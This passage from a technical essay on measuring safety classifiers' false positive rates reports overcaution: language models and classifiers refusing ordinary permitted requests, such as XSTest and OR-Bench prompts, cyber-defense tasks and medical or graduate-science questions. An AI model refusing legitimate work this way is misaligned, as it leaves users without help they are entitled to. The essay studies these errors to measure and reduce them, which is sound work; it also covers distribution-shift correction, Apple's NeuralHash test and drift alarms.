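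Newer logs have other biases. The larger WildChat release contains many prompts from September 2024 onward that follow identical templates, apparently because people used the free service to run automated jobs. A million such prompts provide much less information than a million independent ones. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users chose to share through public links. Over 70% of them come from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude. People are also unlikely to share a question about an embarrassing symptom or a security hole at work, so the log probably lacks many of the harmless requests that a safety classifier wrongly flags.

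All these logs are mostly short chats. The average WildChat conversation has about 2.5 exchanges, while an AI programming tool may work for hours and read hundreds of files. Since Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, a low FPR on chat logs is weak evidence of a low FPR in programming sessions.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

An accurate classifier rarely flags ordinary chat, so researchers also collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use words that also have a dangerous meaning, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke. Others ask about violence in video games or private details of fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise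 get a perfect score.

XSTest is good at locating mistakes. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original instructions, refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts outright. GPT-4 refused 16, and 13 of those were among the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing how often users ask those questions.

To get more prompts, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but still look suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of them, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. *OR-Bench* also includes about 1,000 harder prompts, selected because several leading models had refused them.

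Nobody would use a chatbot that refused 73% of ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues wrote borderline prompts precisely because random samples of natural ones produced very few refusals. To get from a borderline benchmark to a rate for all traffic, one would need to know how common borderline requests are. If *b* is their share of harmless requests, then

FPR on traffic = *b* × FPR on borderline requests + (1 − *b*) × FPR on ordinary requests.

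Suppose a classifier flags 20% of borderline harmless requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones. If one harmless request in 1,000 is borderline, the classifier's false positive rate on real traffic is 0.03%. If one in 100 is, the rate is 0.21%, seven times as high. A benchmark of borderline prompts can estimate the 20%, but not the share of real harmless requests that are borderline. Even the 20% may be wrong for real borderline requests, because the benchmark's prompts were chosen as likely to be wrongly flagged.

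*b* matters less for ranking classifiers, since every classifier on a given service faces the same traffic. If most false alarms fall on borderline requests, the classifier that flags fewer of them will usually have the lower FPR overall. The rankings are also fairly stable across benchmarks of different difficulty. Within most model families, Cui and colleagues found the same order on the 80,000 prompts as on the 1,000 hard ones. But a second classifier that flagged 10% of borderline requests and 0.05% of ordinary ones would do better than the first on the benchmark, yet if one request in 1,000 were borderline, its FPR on traffic would be 0.06%, twice that of the first.

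Recent tests show that a safety filter's measured false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. One version of the filter in *PGuard* (2026) flagged an average of 6.1% of queries on XSTest and OR-Bench, and other versions flagged 13.6% to 15.4%. The averages were lower on real benign queries, at 3.7% to 5.1% for text and 0.1% to 0.6% for queries with images. No single factor would convert the benchmark results into either set of traffic rates. Ordinary test questions can instead understate false positives. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses against jailbreaks led to refusals of less than 1% of science, math and programming questions, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

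*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared two ways of predicting how often a new model will misbehave in real use, for example by producing hateful text. One used hard prompts, which were conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The other had the new model write the next response in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehavior had risen by at least half or fallen by at least a third between two models. The ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases and the hard prompts in only 7, about as many as guessing would. The study didn't measure classifier flags, but borderline benchmarks are also deliberately unrepresentative, so their rankings may not always carry over to real traffic.

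The selection of prompts can also push a rate toward zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one filter blocked 76% to 81% of harmless prompts chosen to be hard, and contrasts this with a filter FPR of 0.0% to 0.4% in work by Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues had kept only images that the filter considered safe and had replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm. This was reasonable for studying attacks that cause false alarms, but it means their rate can't be used to estimate how often the filter raises false alarms when there is no attack.

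### Professional tasks

Testers can estimate the FPR for a particular profession by using tasks from that profession. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition, so the users almost certainly had a legitimate purpose. Three language models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with individual rates from 6.6% to 19.5%. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests without them. Test writers who avoid a profession's alarming vocabulary will therefore get a rate that is too low.

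The false positive rate for one profession's requests contributes to the service's overall FPR in proportion to their share of harmless traffic. If these requests made up 0.1% of harmless traffic and a classifier flagged 12.2% of them, they would add about 0.012 percentage points to the overall FPR. In the running example, about a quarter of the 500 daily flags would then fall on 0.1% of harmless requests.

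Medical questions gave a similar result for Fable 5. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on medical exam questions about anatomy and physiology, and on the diagnosis of well-known inherited metabolic diseases. The refusal rates were well above the rate Anthropic had reported for sessions on all subjects, which was less than 5%. The study couldn't determine whether the biology classifier or another safeguard had caused the refusals, a common problem when testers see only the final response.

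Testers also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which argues that refusal rates misrank leading models on biology research prompts, counts outright refusals separately from responses that deflect the question or answer a narrower version of it. If a classifier only blocks or reroutes requests, counting those actions directly is better when the service reveals them, because testers who count refusals may attribute the model's own refusals to the classifier.

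### Staff, volunteers and synthetic prompts

Developers can usually read what their own employees send. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with the company's programming tool. Such sessions include the long chains of file edits and commands that public chat logs lack, and they can expose serious mistakes before any customer sees them. But AI companies employ few nurses or chemical engineers, and their staff may learn to phrase requests in ways that don't trigger the classifier. A low FPR among staff is therefore good evidence only about programming at a technology company.

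Customers can also volunteer their conversations. The ChatGPT conversations in the OpenAI study came from users who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and excluded business accounts, API requests, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Even 1.3 million such conversations reveal little about how a law firm that pays for confidentiality uses the model. A developer can partly make up for this by paying professionals to do realistic work on a test account.

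A language model can easily write enough synthetic prompts to cover many professions and languages. These prompts are most useful for finding which kinds of requests trigger the classifier. They can't give the false positive rate across all traffic on their own, because the instructions to the model determine the mix of prompts. They also tend to be repetitive, so 10,000 synthetic prompts may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

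A developer with stored prompts that nobody may read can make synthetic prompts more realistic by training a generator on the stored ones with differential privacy, which guarantees that the published result barely depends on any one person's data. The training algorithm limits how much each user can change the model and adds random noise to every update. Engineers can then read, label and share the generated prompts, because the guarantee also covers anything produced from the trained model. The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 1, including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.7), apart from a very small failure probability that most training methods allow.

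Such a generator can learn that 5% of prompts are about tax, since thousands of users contribute to that pattern, but the guarantee is designed to keep it from reliably learning the kind of request that only one laboratory sends. Rare and specialized requests cause many of the false alarms, so an FPR measured on the generated prompts may be too low even if the generator reproduces the common subjects perfectly. The method also fails under zero data retention unless customers allow the developer to train on their prompts before deleting them.

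### From WildChat to production traffic

The best available comparison of a substitute prompt set with real traffic comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds of two systems so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, then measured the share of production traffic that each refused in its first week. They did the same for a two-stage cascade, but applied the 0.1% setting only to its second stage.

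| System | Flag rate on WildChat | Flag rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each response with its prompt | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

On a service with a million requests a day, the flag rates measured on WildChat would mean 1,000 flags a day for each of the first two systems, compared with 730 and 380 at the production rates. The WildChat estimates were the right order of magnitude but too high by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. That is accurate enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new classifier will flag 0.1% or 5% of requests.

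The two systems had the same flag rate on WildChat but production rates that differed almost twofold, so no single correction would have fixed both predictions. Part of the gap may come from differences in traffic, since the first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second guarded the more expensive Claude Opus 4, which may have attracted different users. Part may also be chance, depending on how many WildChat conversations were used to set the thresholds. With 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten flags, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.05% to 0.18%.

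The cascade doesn't provide a third test of WildChat. Its first stage passed only about 10% of traffic to the second and may have cleared some requests that the second would have flagged. If so, the whole cascade would also flag less than 0.1% of WildChat. Its production rate of 0.036% reflects both this filtering and the difference between WildChat and real traffic, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

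All these figures are flag rates, which include correct flags. If harmful requests were rare, the FPRs on production traffic were at most about 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. But the FPR on WildChat may have been lower than 0.1% too. If a third of the first system's flags on WildChat were correct and none of its flags on production traffic were, its FPRs would be 0.067% on WildChat and 0.073% on production traffic, so WildChat would have slightly underestimated the production FPR. Reviewers would have to label the flags from both sources to determine how the FPRs compare.

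The OpenAI study suggests that errors of this size are typical. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, had the model write a new final response, and estimated how often it misbehaved. These estimates differed from the real rates in ChatGPT after release by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For a general chat service, it seems reasonable to treat a WildChat estimate as uncertain by a factor of two or three in either direction. The error could be much larger for a specialized service.

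### Apple's test on 100 million photographs

Apple faced a similar problem in 2021, when it planned to search customers' photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) while limiting its own access to those photos. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the plan. An algorithm called NeuralHash would compute a short code from each photo that a customer uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service. The code was meant to stay the same if someone resized or cropped the photo. The system would compare it with the codes of known abuse images, but Apple could neither see the matching photos nor count them until an account passed a threshold number of matches. Human reviewers would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos before Apple reported anyone.

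Apple had to estimate the rate of false matches before launch, without using its customers' photos. It ran NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that contained no abuse material and found 3 false matches. It also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography, where one might expect more mistakes, and found none.

Apple assumed a much higher rate in its calculations, one false match per million photos. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but one in a million is only about 33 times 3 in 100 million, or one and a half orders of magnitude. The assumption was still cautious for photos like those in the large test, for which the 95% upper limit is about 9 false matches in 100 million. The pornography test, which focused on difficult images, was too small to support the assumption. By the rule of three, zero matches in 500,000 images is consistent with a rate as high as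 6 in a million, six times what Apple called its worst case.

Apple then chose a threshold of 30 matches per account, aiming for a chance of less than one in a trillion of wrongly flagging any given account. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple assumed every customer had more photos than its largest real customer, applied the rate of one false match per million photos, and solved for the threshold. If false matches are independent, a threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. The threshold matters far more than the accuracy of the matching. In a library of 100,000 photos, the chance of at least one false match would be almost 10% at the assumed rate, but the chance of 30 would be far below one in a trillion.

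The calculation assumes that false matches are independent. People often take many nearly identical pictures, and if one matches by accident, the others may match too. If false matches always came in groups of ten, three accidents would be enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of that for a library of 100,000 photos would be about one in six million. That is still small, but it is more than 100,000 times Apple's target. An AI service could also require repeated flags before suspending an account, but it would have to allow for the same clustering. The method doesn't help with blocking individual requests, where one false alarm is enough to stop a user.

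People opposed Apple's plan mainly for reasons other than its error rates. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* says Apple published the 30-match threshold as part of its response. *crypto in context*, a paper on the social side of cryptography, notes that hardly anyone questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Since the system never went into service, nobody could compare the estimate with the false match rate on customers' photos.

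### Building a proxy set

A developer can start by listing the main groups of users and the kinds of work they do, then find a source of prompts for each. Public chat logs can supply everyday requests, while staff and paid professionals can supply long sessions and specialized tasks. A separate collection of borderline prompts helps engineers find weaknesses in the classifier. The developer needs to record each prompt's source, date, language and subject in order to report the FPR for each group and later weight the groups to match real traffic. A single unweighted rate would depend on how many prompts of each kind happened to be available.

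The next step is to remove harmful prompts, but automated filters aren't accurate enough to do this alone. The three-model vote behind OR-Bench wrongly accepted 16% of harmful prompts in a comparison with expert labels. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts are harmful before filtering, about 1.8% of those that remain will be harmful. A perfect classifier would flag all of these and appear to have an FPR of 1.8%, which is 36 times 0.05%. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls its results "apparent" FPRs because its supposedly harmless datasets may contain some unsafe items.

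Instead of checking the whole set by hand, the tester can run the classifier first and have people review only the flagged prompts against the written policy. The tester then removes any harmful prompts the reviewers find from both the false positive count and the total. Harmful prompts that the classifier missed stay in the total, but if they make up 1% of it, they lower the measured FPR by only about 1% of its value. The tester should not use the classifier under test, or a closely related one, to decide which prompts are harmless, because that would remove mistakes the test is supposed to count.

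Prompts that the classifier was trained on also have to be removed, because it will probably handle them better than new ones. A search for exact copies will miss those with small changes in wording. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which generates harmless training prompts that look dangerous, rejects near-duplicates by measuring the similarity between prompts. The same kind of check can compare a proxy set with the training data. Public benchmarks such as XSTest are especially likely to overlap with the training data. Synthetic prompts can be a problem even without copies if the same generator wrote both sets, and Anthropic trained the classifiers in its WildChat comparison on synthetic data. Prompts used to set the classifier's threshold have to be removed too. If the threshold was chosen so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, testing it on WildChat will just give about 0.1% again, so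 a test of its FPR needs other prompts.

A random sample may contain too few prompts from a small group to estimate its FPR well. If one request in 10,000 comes from a virologist, a random sample of 192,000 requests contains only about 19 from virologists. Even if the classifier flags none of those, its FPR for virologists could be as high as 15%. The developer should collect at least 300 independent prompts from each important group, which is enough to rule out an FPR above 1% if none is flagged. The developer should do the same for each important language. English accounts for 78% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat, while German accounts for less than 2% in both. Native speakers who do the relevant work should write the missing prompts, because translations may lose the slang and technical terms that trigger false alarms.

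Finally, a developer needs to replace part of the proxy set regularly. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, and concluded that recent conversations might give better predictions. The developer could replace a third of the prompts every few months and add new ones whenever the product gains a feature, such as the ability to read files. It should keep another part unchanged so that it can compare versions of the classifier on the same prompts. When the policy changes, reviewers have to relabel the flagged prompts under the new rules, including those in the unchanged part.

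## Correcting for a different or changing mix of users

A proxy set rarely has the same mix of subjects as real traffic, but a tester who knows both mixes can often correct for the difference. The tester measures the FPR separately for each subject and averages the results in the proportions of real traffic. Whether this works depends on how the proxy prompts differ from real ones. Statisticians call any such difference, including a change in traffic over time, a distribution shift.

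### Covariate shift and label shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two standard assumptions about what stays fixed when the data changes. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* its reference label. Under covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes but the right label for any given prompt doesn't, so *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. This happens, for example, when more students start asking about viruses. Under label shift, the prevalence of harmful prompts changes, but harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before, so *p*(*x*|*y*) stays the same. This happens when a criminal group sends more of the usual requests for ransomware. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example, because an epidemic makes a disease more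 common without changing its symptoms.

Pure label shift does not change the FPR, because the FPR depends only on harmless requests. Suppose harmful requests in the running example triple from 200 to 600 a day. The classifier still catches 75% of them, or 450, and wrongly flags about 350 harmless requests, as before. Total flags rise from 500 to 800, and the share that are false falls from 70% to 44%, but the FPR stays at 0.035%.

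A developer that trusts this assumption can also estimate the new prevalence from the flag count:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With 800 flags per million this gives 0.06%, which is correct. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* extends the idea to any number of categories and shows that it works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided its error rates are known. When attacks are rare, though, a small error in the FPR can change the estimate a lot. If the FPR had risen unnoticed to 0.05%, the true prevalence would be only 0.04%, and the formula would have counted the extra false alarms as attacks.

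Covariate shift does change the FPR, since classifiers make more mistakes on some prompts than on others.

### Weighting prompts by topic

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Each proxy prompt gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x* in real traffic) / *p*(*x* in the proxy set),

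and the estimated FPR is the total weight of the harmless prompts that the classifier flagged, divided by the total weight of all harmless prompts. A prompt of a kind that is three times as common in real traffic as in the proxy set counts three times.

Nobody knows the probability of an individual prompt, so testers usually group prompts by topic. The formula then becomes a weighted average:

FPR = *s*₁ × FPR₁ + *s*₂ × FPR₂ + …,

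where *s*₁ is the first topic's share of harmless traffic and FPR₁ is the classifier's false positive rate on that topic. Here is an invented classifier with one proxy set and two services:

| Topic | FPR on the topic | Share of proxy set | Share at service A | Share at service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.01% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Coding | 0.05% | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| Health | 0.5% | 8% | 9.5% | 10% |
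| Life science | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Overall FPR | | 0.157% | 0.10% | 0.33% |

The unweighted proxy result of 0.157% is 1.5 times the true figure for service A and less than half the figure for service B. Nearly all of this error comes from life science, which makes up 2% of the proxy prompts but 64% of the false alarms on them. Moving ten percentage points of traffic from general questions to coding would raise the overall FPR by only 0.004 percentage points, whereas moving one point from general questions to life science would raise it by 0.05 percentage points. A tester therefore needs accurate traffic shares for the few topics on which the classifier often fires, but rough estimates are enough for the rest.

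How often real classifiers trigger can differ this much between topics. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the average at under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%, which implies that the model refused roughly 40% of the questions.

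Topic weighting needs a weaker assumption than pure covariate shift. Within each topic, such as life science, the classifier must have the same FPR on harmless prompts in the proxy set as in real traffic, but the prevalence of harmful prompts can change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies this kind of change, where the labels and a few features shift together, and proves that under its assumptions the data can still determine a classifier's performance.

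The flag count is an easy way to check the result. The service in the running example has 500 flags per million, so its FPR can't be higher than 0.05%. If topic weighting gave 0.10%, at least one of the shares or topic FPRs would have to be wrong.

### Topic shares when prompts are private

Developers can often count conversations by topic without anyone reading a prompt. Software can assign a topic to each conversation and release only the totals, as systems for private usage summaries do. Under zero data retention, the software has to do this while it handles the request. A classifier with a broad first stage already provides some of this information. For example, the probe in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard examines all traffic, so the share of conversations it escalates is a rough upper estimate of the share about security.

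Account records help too. A developer knows which product each request came through, and usually the customer's industry, the language and whether the model was reading code or spreadsheets. It can also ask large customers what their staff use the model for. Published usage studies are a last resort, since the mix of users can differ greatly between companies.

Errors in automatic topic labels matter most for rare topics. Suppose life science makes up 0.5% of traffic, as at service A, and the topic software finds all of it but also mislabels 1% of everything else as life science. The measured share would be about 1.5%, three times the true share, and the estimated FPR would rise from 0.10% to 0.15%. The correction for label shift fixes this when applied to topics instead of the harmful and harmless classes. If the tester knows from labeled prompts that the software mislabels 1% of other requests,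 the true share is (1.495% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or 0.5%.

Strictly speaking, each topic's share should be its share of harmless requests. For most topics this makes no difference, but if a tenth of security requests are attacks, the tester should reduce that topic's share accordingly.

### Missing topics and different prompts on the same topic

Importance weighting can't help with a topic that the proxy set lacks, because there are no prompts on that topic to reweight. Garg and colleagues include this limit in their definition of covariate shift, which requires that everything in the target data could also have occurred in the source data. If 1% of service A's traffic is industrial chemistry and the proxy set has no chemistry, the FPR on that 1% could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall FPR could be anything from 0.10% to 1.10%.

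The estimate can be wrong even when every topic share is right, because the prompts within a topic may differ between the proxy set and real traffic. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of students' questions about life science and 21% of professionals' questions. A proxy set with four students for every professional gives the 5% in the table. If professionals send 70% of the life science requests at service B, the true rate on the topic is 15%, and the overall FPR is 0.83% instead of 0.33%. Splitting the topic into student and professional questions corrects the error, but only if the tester thinks to do it and can find both shares.

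A classifier's false positive rate can differ widely between two sets of ordinary prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open language models, with each threshold set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On WildChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless WildChat prompts, depending on the model.

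Some of this was chance, since each threshold rested on only 200 Dolly prompts. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly explain rates only up to about 9%, and most were higher. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Two of the detectors had been built using other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and the held-out Dolly prompts got unusually low scores, which is a reason to distrust Dolly for setting those detectors' thresholds. Thresholds transferred better between WildChat and ToxicChat, another collection of real users' prompts. The study didn't test weighting by topic, so we don't know how much of the gap that would have closed. I would guess well short of all of it, since people type to chatbots in a different style from people writing instructions for a dataset.

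### When a few prompts carry most of the weight

Weighting also costs precision. If coding agents send 90% of a service's requests but supply only 1% of a proxy set of 10,000 prompts, each of those 100 prompts gets a weight of 90, and the other 9,900 count for almost nothing. The effective sample size measures the loss:

*n*ₑ = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of prompts when all weights are the same, and here it is about 123. If the classifier flagged none of the 100 coding prompts, the FPR on coding could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Because coding makes up 90% of the service's traffic, that alone could put the service's FPR as high as 2.7%.

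The formula treats all prompts alike, so it can overstate the effective sample size when the classifier flags heavily weighted prompts more often than others. For service B and a proxy set of 10,000 prompts, the formula gives an effective size of about 6,700, but calculating the error topic by topic gives about 4,600. The estimated false positive rate is 0.33%, plus or minus 0.16 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 life science prompts. Adding 800 more would reduce the margin to about 0.09 points, while doubling the whole proxy set in its existing proportions would reduce it only to 0.12.

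A tester can limit the weights, but this introduces some bias. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes a method that raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With λ = 0.5, the estimate for service A is 0.12%, between the raw 0.157% and the correct 0.10%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of picking a single λ because it doesn't account for uncertainty about how much correction is right.

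Some methods calculate a weight for every prompt instead of every topic. They train a model to tell proxy prompts from real ones, then convert its confidence into a ratio of probabilities. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed silently for three of four safety classifiers. The model worked from embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier computes to represent a text. With thousands of numbers per prompt, it could perfectly separate the calibration prompts from the new traffic, so every calibration prompt got the minimum weight. Equal weights correct nothing, but they give the highest possible effective sample size, so that check would not reveal the failure. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped in Leong's tests, but the new prompts there were all harmful and the old ones all harmless, a much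 cruder change than a different mix of customers. Topic weights are coarser than prompt weights, but an engineer can easily see when they make no sense.

### Why unlabeled traffic is never enough

Even a developer with enough computing power to analyze every real prompt automatically would, in general, still need assumptions like these. Garg and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the labeled source data and the unlabeled target prompts is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target, unless some assumption fixes the labels of the target prompts.

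Suppose flags in the running example double overnight from 500 to 1,000 per million. Under covariate shift, suspicious-looking requests have become twice as common and 70% of them are still harmless, so there are 700 false alarms and the FPR is 0.07%. Under label shift, harmless users behave as before and attackers account for the whole increase, so the FPR is still 0.035%. In a third case, a news story has led thousands of curious people to ask about a cyberattack, all 500 new flags are wrong, and the FPR is 0.085%. The service would see the same prompts and flags in all three cases, and could tell them apart only by labeling some of the new flags.

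Methods that claim to predict accuracy from unlabeled data therefore rely on some assumption. Garg and colleagues also propose such a method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled source examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the same threshold is then the estimate of the new error rate. In their experiments, mainly on image classifiers, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, though they say it must fail for some shifts. It suits safety classifiers badly because, at an FPR of 0.05%, a proxy set of 10,000 harmless prompts contains about five errors, too few to set the threshold reliably.

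Reweighting can't correct for a change in the right labels when the prompts stay the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) demonstrates this with systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed instead, reweighting didn't help because there was no change in the prompts to correct for. A new policy changes a safety classifier's correct labels in the same way. Once Anthropic allowed Fable users to search for software vulnerabilities, flags on those prompts went from correct to false positives, and only relabeling the prompts could reveal the change.

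### Reporting a range

The assumptions can't be checked from unlabeled traffic, so a tester can report how much the answer changes when they are relaxed. Suppose now that service A's developer knows the mix only roughly: life science makes up 0.5% to 2% of harmless traffic, health 8% to 12%, coding 40% to 50%, and general questions the rest. The first row of the table assumes nothing about the mix, and each later row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

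| Assumption | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Topic FPRs are right, topic shares unknown | 0.01% | 5% |
| Topic shares lie within the stated limits | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| Another 0.1% of traffic is on topics missing from the proxy set | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| Topic FPRs may be wrong by a factor of two | 0.045% | 0.48% |
| The service flags 0.2% of all requests | 0.045% | 0.20% |

Knowing the shares even roughly removes most of the initial range. The flag count then removes more than half of the range added to allow for missing topics and wrong topic FPRs. The factor of two is a judgment, and the tester should say where it came from. The earlier comparisons of WildChat with production traffic support a factor of two or three for a general chat service, though they used raw estimates without topic weighting.

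A range like this is more useful when it informs a decision, such as whether to promise an FPR below 0.5%. The developer can calculate how high the FPR on life science prompts would have to be to break that promise. With life science at 2% of traffic and the other topics at their worst within the stated limits, it would have to be about 21%, four times the measured rate. A few hundred well-chosen life science prompts would be enough to confirm or rule out a rate that high.

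### The August 2026 biology update

The same classifier can affect groups of users differently, as the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier shows. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new examples. The new version was meant to allow everyday questions about symptoms and lab results while still blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. In Anthropic's tests across its products, the update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%.

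Fallbacks of all kinds reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, the chat service, and by 55% on Cowork, a tool for office work. On Claude Code the drop was 17%, and on the developer platform, through which other companies use the model, it was 7%. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and other fallbacks stayed the same, dividing each total by 85% gives biology's share of fallbacks before the update:

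| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's implied share before | Biology's implied share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The implied shares are plausible, since people ask a chat service about their health and a programming tool about code, but they depend on the assumption that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every platform. On Claude.ai, biology fallbacks must have fallen by at least 67% unless other fallbacks fell too. On the developer platform, they could have fallen by much less than 85% if biology's share was larger than implied.

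A company that used Fable through the developer platform and expected 85% fewer interruptions would have seen a smaller reduction. An average over the four products would also depend on how the fallbacks were divided among them. If 90% of the fallbacks were on the developer platform and the rest on Claude.ai, the total would have fallen by 13%, but with the proportions reversed it would have fallen by 61%.

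The 85% figure is the drop in all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. If users kept sending the same requests and everything the new version let through was harmless, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were false alarms. Calculating a false positive rate for biology would also require the number of harmless biology requests.

### Why the mix changes

The mix of users keeps changing after launch. If an outbreak raised the share of health questions in the proxy mix from 8% to 16%, and the share of general questions fell by the same amount, the overall FPR would rise from 0.157% to 0.20%. The real rise would probably be larger, because people would ask how the disease spreads and how it infects cells, and the classifier is more likely to flag those questions than one about a sore knee.

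New products can lead users to attempt tasks that the proxy set doesn't cover. In longer agent tasks, the classifier reads more files and search results per request, which may change the false positive rate per request. The rate per session also rises with the number of requests.

Access programs can lower a classifier's FPR without improving the classifier. When Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026, organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If three quarters of the life science users in the proxy mix moved to another model, the FPR would fall from 0.157% to about 0.08% only because the mix of users had changed.

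### Drift alarms

Since nobody can relabel traffic every day, developers can monitor quantities that need no labels and investigate when they change. Leong tested an alarm that compares the most recent 100 or 200 classifier scores with an earlier reference sample. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and goes off when that gap is larger than nearly all those seen in 50 simulated streams without a shift. In 86.8% of cases, the alarm detected the shift and did not go off on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

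Those shifts were drastic, with mostly harmful prompts suddenly replacing harmless ones. A change in the FPR is far harder to detect with this test. With two samples of 100 scores, the distributions must differ by about 19 percentage points for the test to detect a shift. If the FPR doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, the distributions near the threshold move apart by only 0.05 percentage points, and the test would need about 15 million scores in each sample.

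Counting high scores is much more sensitive. A developer can pick a score below the threshold that 1% of requests normally exceed, which on the example service means 10,000 requests a day. If requests are independent, that count varies by about 100 from day to day, so a rise of 5% would stand out. The developer could then notice a change before many of the requests reached the threshold. Clustered users make the count vary more, so the developer should measure the normal variation instead of assuming it.

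False alarms are the other difficulty. When Leong tested one classifier on more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until the alarm was recalibrated on representative prompts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets its alarms to ignore increases too small to matter, and accepts a threshold only if few simulations without drift produce any alarm over ten replayed streams. But all its streams came from one constructed source, so the false alarm rate could be quite different on another service.

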